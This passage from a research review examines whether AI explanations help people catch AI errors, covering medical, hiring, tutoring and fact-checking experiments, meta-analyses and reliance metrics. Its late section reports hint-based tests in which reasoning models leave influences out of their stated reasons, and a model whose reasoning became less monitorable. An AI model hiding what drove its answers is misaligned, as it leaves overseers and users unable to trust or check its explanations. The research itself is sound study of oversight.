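Explanations therefore added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. Weighting each effect by how often it occurred gives the net gain:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

Explanations made the students more accurate overall but worse at resisting the AI's errors. If neither effect changed in size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, of the time.

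An experiment that used only correct advice would make explanations look even better. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants never received a wrong recommendation. If Khanna and colleagues had also used only correct advice, they would have reported only the 6.3 points.

### How much of the harm came from the explanation

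Over-reliance is clearest when a student first favoured the right drug and then received wrong advice. In an earlier draft of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, *AI Transparency Paradox*, these students initially placed 79.9% on the correct drug. That fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation, and to 21.3% after wrong advice with one.

The recommendation alone lowered these students' accuracy by about 44 percentage points, and the explanation lowered it by another 14. Withholding explanations would have prevented only the smaller loss. But among students who started with the wrong drug and received correct advice, final accuracy was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

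Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate each student must have believed the AI to be, assuming the student updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Students who saw correct advice behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it came with an explanation and 83.9% accurate when it didn't. The AI's true accuracy was 73%, so explanations account for only 4.3 points of the 15.2-point gap that the paper emphasizes. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 79.2% with explanations and 75.8% without.

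Believing that the AI was 80% accurate may not have been a mistake. The instructions gave its accuracy only as above 70%, so a student who guessed 80% had no way to know the actual figure.

The results for confidence are more worrying. Khanna and colleagues scored confidence from 0.2, for points spread evenly over the five drugs, to 1, for certainty. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised confidence from 0.840 to 0.886. A doctor who feels surer of a wrong answer has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

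Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take a convincing reason as a sign that the answer is right. In likelihood-ratio terms, a convincing reason has a ratio of 1, and the students act as if it were higher. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure whether the reasons were equally convincing.

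### Probabilities did not cancel the effect

Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities, such as "70% atorvastatin, 30% fenofibrate", and by 3.1 points when it named a single drug, although one might expect probabilities to make students more cautious. Only the 6.6-point drop was statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues suspect that a persuasive explanation of why the AI favoured one drug makes people forget that it also expressed doubt.

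They did not test whether the two losses differ. With standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points, the 3.5-point gap between the losses could easily be due to chance.

The table can also be read more favorably to showing probabilities. When the AI's advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities without explanations chose the correct drug most often, at 18.2%. Adding explanations lowered this to 11.6%, still slightly above the 10.4% for students who saw one drug and no explanation. Part of the advantage may have come from the second drug on the list, which must sometimes have been the correct one. The results for wrong advice give a designer who has decided to show explanations no reason to hide the AI's uncertainty.

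### The students with most to lose

Khanna and colleagues grouped the students by how good their first answers and how concentrated their first bets were. Students with poor but confident first answers, whom they call overconfident novices, gained 14.9 points from explanations when the advice was right and lost 3.7 when it was wrong, a net gain of 9.9. Students with good but hesitant first answers, the "humble experts", gained 3.6 and lost 12.4, a net loss of 0.7.

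Much of this follows from each group's accuracy without explanations. When the AI was wrong, the overconfident novices without explanations chose the correct drug only 8.6% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The humble experts chose it 22.4% of the time, and explanations lowered that to 10.0%.

This casts doubt on the idea that knowledge makes explanations safe, since the students best placed to notice a mistake were the ones whom explanations led to accept it. But the comparison was exploratory. Among the hesitant students, explanations of wrong advice lowered the performance of the competent ones by 9.3 points more than that of the others, with a standard error of 6.3, which is too uncertain to base a policy on. The humble experts' net loss of 0.7 could also easily be due to chance.

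### Explaining only some of the advice

Khanna and colleagues use these results to simulate two policies for explaining selectively. One shows an explanation only when the AI's stated confidence passes a threshold, and the other only to students whose own first answers are below the median. They estimate gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points, respectively, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything, and conclude that selective explanation can increase the gain by up to 43%.

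The gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points can't be compared directly with the 3.3 points from always explaining, because they are averages over only the cases that receive an explanation (52% under the first policy and 50% under the second). The other cases gain nothing, so each policy yields about 2.3 points averaged over all cases, less than always explaining does.

Selective explanation might still be the better safeguard. Always explaining makes wrong advice more persuasive, and this alone lowers overall accuracy by 1.3 points. By the paper's estimates, the selective policies would reduce that loss to between 0.3 and 0.5 points. A hospital would give up some right answers to accept fewer wrong ones, which may be sensible if the wrong ones are dangerous. By the same reasoning, never explaining anything would protect the hospital best.

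The confidence threshold also barely separated the AI's correct answers from its errors, since the AI was right in 74.4% of the cases above the threshold and 73.4% of all cases.

The paper also values always explaining at $1.82 billion a year and explaining to weaker students at $2.59 billion. It assumes 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per diagnostic error. Multiplying those by 3.3 points gives about $182 billion, a hundred times the published $1.82 billion. Neither number deserves much weight, because a gain in probability on an exam question does not show that misdiagnoses would fall by the same amount.

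Khanna and colleagues treat the EU AI Act as mandating universal explanation. Article 13 does not go that far, so their experiment is evidence against a stricter rule than the one the EU adopted. They propose requiring developers to show by randomised trial that explanations improve decisions, which is close to the "gold standard" that Laux and Ruschemeier describe for oversight.

The earlier draft's abstract gives the main effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, but its table gives 6.3 and 4.9, with the same group averages as the later version. A regression reported in both versions gives 6.0 and 4.4. The abstract's figures appear to come from an older analysis. The draft also says that uncertain students suffered most, but the 14.4-point loss it cites was among students who had started with the right drug. These errors don't change the direction of the main result, but they are a reason to trust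 the simple averages more than the claims based on them.

It is harder to say whether the averages apply to practising doctors. Khanna and colleagues think doctors under time pressure would be more easily misled than students. They may be right, but a doctor who has prescribed statins for twenty years may hold to her first answer more firmly than a fifth-year student. The questions also resemble an exam more than clinical practice, with five options, one correct answer and all the relevant facts provided.

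### Does experience in the job help?

Five hiring experiments published in 2024 allow a comparison of students with people who do the work. In all, 1,403 participants played a recruiter for a car company that needed a head of quality management. Each read 16 two-page CVs, checked them against a list of criteria and decided which candidates were suitable. Everyone outside the control groups also saw advice, three-quarters of which was right.

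The first two experiments gave no explanations and compared advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI. One tested 370 students and the other tested 242 human-resources employees. The two groups performed almost identically without advice, at about 68% correct, and both often followed wrong advice. The employees had three years' experience on average, but this may have made little difference because the task came with strict criteria that anybody could apply.

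The other three experiments added explanations, but only for students, so they can't show whether recruiters would use the explanations better. In two of them, colours marked the words in the CV that had influenced the AI. The first had a limit of 60 seconds per CV and the second had no limit. Neither significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but with no time limit, the colours led students to follow right advice more often.

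The third experiment replaced the colours with a bar for each criterion, green if the candidate fully met it and red if not. When every bar was green but the AI called the candidate unsuitable, students could see the contradiction on the screen. Performance did not improve, and students who saw the bars felt more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

This result seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where people did use a visible contradiction. One difference is that a line through a wall shows that the AI is wrong, whereas a bar shows the AI's own opinion of a candidate. A student who noticed that the bars and the verdict disagreed still had to read the CV to find out which was right.

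In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did give explanations to people with relevant training, comparing 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Everyone judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively after a maths problem, for instance by mentioning the pupil's effort instead of saying "good job". Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand. Participants saw GPT-4's verdict and, depending on the condition, its reasons in text, highlights on the praise, or both. The verdict was wrong on 4 of the 20 items in each condition.

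| What participants saw | Tutors: over-reliance | Tutors: under-reliance | Lay people: over-reliance | Lay people: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 25.1% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 75.5% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and text | 75.0% | 15.6% | 79.7% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65.4% | 20.2% | 79.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict, text and highlights | 71.8% | 16.0% | 83.9% | 8.3% |

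The "No AI" row shows the errors people made on the same kinds of item without an AI verdict. Tutors would have made about half of the AI's mistakes on their own, so the 66% over-reliance rate overstates how much the verdict swayed them.

Across both groups, text made people reject fewer right verdicts and accept more wrong ones, while highlights had no significant effect on either. For the tutors, text lowered under-reliance by 5.0 points and raised over-reliance by 9.0. Because 80% of the verdicts were right, these changes amount to a gain of about 2 points in team accuracy (0.8 × 5.0 − 0.2 × 9.0). Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on accuracy, which is unsurprising because the two changes partly offset each other.

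Tutors followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often than lay people did, but they also rejected more of its right ones. They seem to have been warier of the AI in general. Their overall accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 74.7% for lay people and the 80% the AI would have scored alone. When the AI gave its reasons in text without highlights, tutors and lay people no longer differed significantly in over-reliance.

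This is a poor test of expertise because the tutors were no better than lay people at the task without AI (69.6% correct versus 71.4%). The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22, and everyone had just completed the same short training module. A real test needs professionals who clearly outperform novices when they work alone.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and it was much smaller than the 4.7 points that radiologists gained from heat maps in Senoner's experiment. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could account for some of the improvement.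 Their totals combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the heat maps helped surgeons reject the AI's errors.

### What a vignette leaves out

Vignette experiments may understate what explanations can do, because participants can only enter an answer. A doctor who doubts a recommendation at work can examine the patient again, order a scan, call a colleague or wait until morning, and getting more evidence is often the best response to a doubtful explanation. If a strange heat map would have led one of Jabbour's clinicians to request another test, the experiment could not have recorded it.

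These experiments may also make explanations look more useful than they are, because they put one on the screen and give the participant little else to do. Tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment took 5.9 seconds per item with the verdict alone and 10.3 seconds with a text explanation. Someone marking two hundred pieces of work late at night may not take the extra four seconds. Chen and colleagues wonder whether overloaded teachers would read the reasons.

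The experiments also give clinicians little time to become familiar with a tool. Jabbour's clinicians saw only three predictions from a biased model. A radiologist who used the same tool every day might eventually notice that its heat maps highlight the spine whenever the patient is old, much as Wood's handler learns what a dog's sniffing means. Or she might stop looking at the maps after a week. Ethnographers who watch radiologists at work are better placed to find out which happens.

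Every AI-assisted case in these experiments also came with an opinion from the system, so none of them tested errors of omission.

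## Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

Most of the experiments with lay people and professionals were too small to distinguish a slight benefit from no benefit. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, so it can detect effects that a single experiment would miss. But one average may combine tasks as different as solving mazes, judging hotel reviews and reading X-rays, as well as different kinds of explanation and AI systems with different error rates.

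*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between set answers, such as "fake" or "genuine", and separate groups worked with and without explanations. To compare results across studies, Haag divided the difference in average accuracy between two groups by the standard deviation of accuracy among participants. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

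| Comparison | Effect on accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs no AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations vs AI alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| Only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Only studies with some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| Only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

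Most of the benefit came from the AI's advice. The 0.09 for adding explanations rests on 7,706 participants, and even that small gain is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance by checking how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported all their results. The higher the risk, the larger the reported benefit, and without the four worst studies the average is no longer statistically significant. (Haag calls the effect in the "some concerns" group significant, with a p-value of 0.02, which doesn't fit an interval that includes zero.)

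About half of the variation between the averaged results was beyond what chance would produce, although most of that excess came from five unusual results. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show which inputs mattered, explanations that present similar examples, and counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have altered the output. Nearly all of the explanations were post hoc, so the average is weak evidence about inherently interpretable models.

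Converting results to a common scale can distort them. A person's accuracy score is noisier over 10 decisions than over 50. If everyone has the same true accuracy of 75%, a gain of two percentage points from explanations becomes an effect of about 0.15 in an experiment with 10 decisions per person and 0.33 in one with 50.

### Accuracy and over-reliance in the pooled results

Haag's figures all measure accuracy, and they depend partly on how often the researchers had the AI give wrong advice. If explanations always helped and harmed people as much as they did the Chinese medical students, they would raise accuracy by 5.2 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time, but by only 0.7 points with one that was right half the time, even though each piece of wrong advice would do the same harm in both cases. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy explained differences between studies,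 because too few studies reported it or it varied too little.

Schemmer and colleagues published a smaller meta-analysis of nine articles in 2022. Haag reports that they also found a small effect of explanations over AI advice alone, but it was not statistically significant, which Haag attributes to the small number of articles. Haag's own estimate loses significance when the weakest studies are excluded, so the two analyses agree more closely than their main results suggest.

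A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This is compatible with Haag's finding that AI helps people, because the comparison is tougher. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI 80% and the two together 77%, the AI has improved the person's accuracy, but the pair is still less accurate than the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that doctors with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

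Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, attribute such losses partly to complacency and automation bias. That can be right when the person is more accurate than the AI. But an operator who accepts every output is as accurate as the AI, and to be less accurate, she must reject right outputs more often than she corrects wrong ones. So when the AI is more accurate than the person, over-reliance alone cannot explain the loss, and a rule that made operators more sceptical could make it worse.

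In their 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues pooled study results and calculated that wrong advice from clinical decision-support software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. That is a relative increase, for example from 30% to about 38%. The result supports the worry behind opacity limits, but it does not show whether explanations reduce the harm from wrong advice.

### A review that favours verification

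*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies without pooling their effects. Romeo and Conti searched four databases for experiments on automation bias or over-reliance, published in English in peer-reviewed journals between January 2015 and April 2025. Two researchers screened the results. Romeo and Conti report that their search terms missed several relevant studies, so they added others from reference lists and their own files.

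The reviewers also excluded conference proceedings, where much of this research appears, including the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The 35 studies had 19,774 participants in total, but 9,000 took part in a single experiment on identifying aeroplanes. Healthcare was the most common field, with 11 studies.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Among 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heat maps helped only when the AI was right, and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In an experiment on screening chemotherapy prescriptions, none of four kinds of explanation significantly improved people's ability to spot wrong recommendations.

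Changing the amount of detail in explanations did not solve the problem either. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In the hiring experiments, complex explanations added to people's mental load. Romeo and Conti count the maze experiments as an exception because explanations there worked by making checking easier.

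They therefore want designs that make people verify the AI's output. One of their main reasons is an experiment in which 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose job candidates. Participants who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, while stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

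This evidence is only suggestive because participants chose how much to check, and the thorough ones may have been better at choosing candidates anyway. In the same experiment, showing one overall score per candidate instead of several made people check less, but their decisions were no worse.

Romeo and Conti also cite the experiments on cognitive forcing, which are stronger evidence because researchers randomly assigned the designs. Romeo and Conti favour letting people decide first and using the AI as a second opinion. They also describe a design that withholds the AI's verdict and shows a doctor similar past cases, some supporting her first judgment and some contradicting it.

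Neither approach is certain to work. In one of the reviewed studies, doctors who decided first tended to cling to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much later when it agreed. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested questions meant to make people reflect on the AI's suggestions about diabetes and diet, and found no significant gain in accuracy. With only 18 participants per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

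Romeo and Conti did not pool effects, so their review can't show how much over-reliance any of these designs would prevent. But it is more direct evidence about over-reliance than Haag's average, because most of the studies they reviewed measured how often people agreed with wrong recommendations.

### Opposite verdicts on the same intervention

Three of the 35 studies, one of them with 124 police officers, found no automation bias. Their participants mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. How serious this pattern looks depends on whether the measure of over-reliance counts people accepting wrong advice they already agreed with.

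Raees and Papangelis found several measures in use across their 22 experiments, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | Experiments using it | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | Correct final decisions | Rises if people accept more from a good system, errors included |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Wrong outputs accepted | Falls if people reject more outputs of every kind |
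| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer | Rises if people adopt any advice |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | Rises if people ignore all advice |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Right outputs rejected | Falls if people accept everything |
| Agreement | 8 | Final decisions that match the advice | Rises whether the advice is right or wrong |
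| Switching | 8 | First answers changed after the advice | Misses wrong advice that matches the first answer |

Suppose an experimenter tests an operator on 20 cases in which the AI's yes-or-no advice is wrong, both before and after her employer trains her to judge cases better. Before the training, her first answer is right in 5 cases, and she sticks to it in 4 of those 5. Afterwards, her first answer is right in 12 cases, and she sticks to it in 8 of those 12. She never changes an answer that matches the AI's advice.

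Over-reliance falls from 16 cases out of 20 (80%) to 12 (60%), so the training looks like a success. But she now switches to wrong advice in 4 cases instead of 1, and her relative self-reliance drops from 80% to 67%, which makes it look like a failure. Both calculations are correct. Over-reliance measures how many wrong outputs get through, which matters most to the people affected, while relative self-reliance measures how often she keeps a right answer when the AI contradicts it.

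Mishra and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in a preregistered experiment with 240 people judging used-car prices. Their AI combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

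People who saw everything scored 66.9% for appropriate reliance, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the combined advice, but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%). If the appropriate-reliance score covers all decisions, they must have accepted right advice more often (about 77% of the time, compared with about 68%), which more than offset the additional wrong advice they accepted. A score for appropriate reliance, like accuracy, can therefore improve while over-reliance gets worse.

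The separate assessments affected participants mainly when the assessments agreed. Participants took the agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the advice was no more reliable than usual, and disagreement did not make them more careful. So the system had become less opaque and its advice more persuasive, but its errors were no easier to find.

Measures of trust and agreement can also mislead reviewers. The less protective designs in the cognitive forcing experiment would have looked better on trust ratings, and Schoeffer's gendered highlights would have looked like a safeguard because they lowered agreement.

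For these reasons, reviewers cannot simply count successes and failures. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, and explanations based on examples or input features among those that had no effect. But the experiments did not all measure the same thing, and 20 of the 22 used novices.

Medical studies often report too little data for a reviewer to pool the effect of explanations on over-reliance, which requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong AI outputs. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of studies of clinicians using AI, found that researchers measured performance much more often than trust or agreement with the AI, and that only five studies measured all three.

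## Tests of explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations in the pooled experiments were highlights, bars or scores that a separate procedure had calculated. A large language model writes its own explanation in the same fluent prose as its answer, and it can do this even when the answer is wrong. To prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took 12 factual questions and asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each was correct, then why the incorrect answer was correct. ChatGPT gave a paragraph of reasons each time.

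A supplier can attach a paragraph of reasons to every output at almost no cost, however opaque the model is, so a rule that requires only an explanation is easy to meet. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models imitate experts by using citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and that they present invented facts in the same tone as real ones. Operators therefore cannot rely on clumsy or hesitant wording to warn them of an error.

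Researchers have run experiments to test which answers readers accept and whether a model's stated reasons are the real reasons for its answers.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, which was preregistered, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves, and they never learned which answers were right.

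| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the accuracy on right and wrong answers. Participants who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On such questions, the wrong answer tends to look more plausible.

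Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Averaged over responses with and without links, acceptance rose from about 70% to 79% for right answers and from about 73% to 80% for wrong ones. Links on their own had the effect people hope explanations will have, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10. But most of this protection against wrong answers disappeared when an explanation accompanied the links.

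A company might still choose to show both links and an explanation. Adding an explanation to the links raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If those effects stayed the same size, showing both would lead to more correct decisions than links alone with any AI that was right more than about 57% of the time, but users would also miss more of the AI's errors.

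The links helped even though people rarely opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and people opened at least one link in only about 26% of the responses that had any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though this may be because careful people click more. Even 37.0% is low, given that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

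Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with such an explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions. Something else about those three may have made people doubtful.

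### Evidence on the same screen

If people seldom follow links, a designer can put the evidence on the same page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did this in an experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could open the two documents it had used with one click, without leaving the page. The researchers removed the names of the documents' sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable.

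One group also saw reasons for the model's verdict, another saw what had made the model more or less certain, and the third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty. Participants then chose to use the model's verdict or to "do more research".

The explanations made no significant difference. People used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39.5% when they had reasons for the verdict and 32.1% when they had reasons for the uncertainty. They used 72.8%, 76.1% and 71.4% of the right verdicts, respectively. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. People given reasons for the verdict did use slightly more of both the right and the wrong verdicts, as in many earlier experiments.

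Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations reduced this reading. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one. An explanation can therefore replace the check it was meant to encourage, at least for some readers.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI's output successfully regardless of which explanation they saw. That may be true, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without it. The low rates also can't be compared with those in the Theta experiment, because Warren's participants could ask for more research instead of committing to an answer.

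An earlier version of the task asked only whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Three people who tried it mostly read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim. The testers' behaviour suggests that people with good evidence and enough time may not need the AI's verdict, though few operators have that much time.

### Showing the model's step-by-step reasoning

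Many recent language models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, because this improves their answers. Companies often show users this reasoning, or a summary of it. A reader might then find the step where the model went wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

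| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The claim fits the one-sided argument better. But each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so differences of 4 or even 7 points could be chance. For the same reason, the evidence for showing arguments both for and against, which they recommend, is weak so far, though the idea is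 promising.

Participants' opinions of the reasoning were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. But they judged only 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a much larger preregistered experiment on what happens when a person has information that the AI lacks. In it, 752 people played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, only the participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this rating. An officer in Madrid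 who had heard about a threat that the form didn't cover would be in a similar position.

Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. In the second half, their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

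This suggests that some of the added agreement was misplaced, although Chen and colleagues did not separately count how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations. The improvement may also have been smaller partly because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI knew everything they did. Neither experiment directly shows that visible reasoning makes people accept more wrong answers, since one found no change and the other measured only overall agreement.

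A model's reasoning can protect readers only if they notice its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported one in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3% where it included an invented detail, and only 39.4% where it skipped an important step. When the reasoning had no errors, 15.5% of people reported one.

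Omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning that such models produced without tampering. A confident tone lowered the odds that people reported an error by roughly 40% compared with a neutral tone. Detection rates are probably lower in ordinary work, where no one asks the operator after each output whether the reasoning contains a mistake.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

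Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations at least partly reflected how it had reached its answers. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, strongly rejected the idea.

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons directly, but they can plant one and see whether the model mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researchers ask the question again and add a line stating that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the added line probably changed its answer. They then look for any mention of the professor in the reasoning. Over many questions,

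faithfulness rate = cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning mentions it / cases where the hint changed the answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models with public weights and reported 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer it gave the user in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. By subtraction, it mentioned the hint in both in the remaining 32.3%.

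In cases where a hint decided the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 88% of the time, and the final answer mentioned it about 33% of the time. The lower figure matters for limits on opacity because the explanation most operators see is the paragraph that accompanies the answer.

Faithfulness rates also vary considerably between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 56.9% for the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think. Longer reasoning was not more faithful, as the OLMo model typically wrote about four times as much as the OpenAI model. By a cruder keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers.

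A high score on this test offers only limited reassurance, because the test covers one influence that the researchers chose. Reasoning that mentions the professor may still leave out other influences on the answer. A low score can also mislead, because models sometimes change their answers at random, and then there is no influence to report. These results also come from open-weight models, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. The companies behind the leading closed models appear to show users only summaries, as Palod and colleagues point out, so an operator may not see the reasoning itself.

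Regulators also can't assume that reasoning will stay as informative as it is now. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company reported that the model's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. It differs from the faithfulness rate in a hint test, but a rule that relied on operators reading a model's reasoning would need both. Keeping reasoning readable might reduce performance, and such a rule could also lose much of its value when a supplier moves to a newer model.

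### Faithful reasons and checkable reasons

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the fact-checking experiment and separates three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, plausibility to people, and usefulness for what they want to do. An explanation can have any one of these without the others.

In the exam experiment, DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments for answers that a different model, DeepSeek R1, had already given, so the arguments were not a record of how R1 had worked. Participants still rated them helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

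The links in the Theta experiment also had no role in producing the answers. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The links revealed nothing about how ChatGPT worked, but they still led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

None of these experiments varied both the explanation's faithfulness and whether readers could check it, so the effects in the following table are inferences from their separate results.

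| | The reader can check it | The reader cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Example: the passage that the model actually based its answer on. Inferred effect: over-reliance falls if people read the passage, and they can also see when the model used a bad source. | Example: a true record of a calculation beyond the reader's ability. Inferred effect: little protection, unless the record mentions something plainly wrong, such as copying a hint. |
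| **Unfaithful** | Example: a relevant document found after the model had answered. Inferred effect: over-reliance falls if people read the document, but the model's real reason stays hidden. | Example: a persuasive argument written to fit the answer. Inferred effect: over-reliance stays high or rises. |

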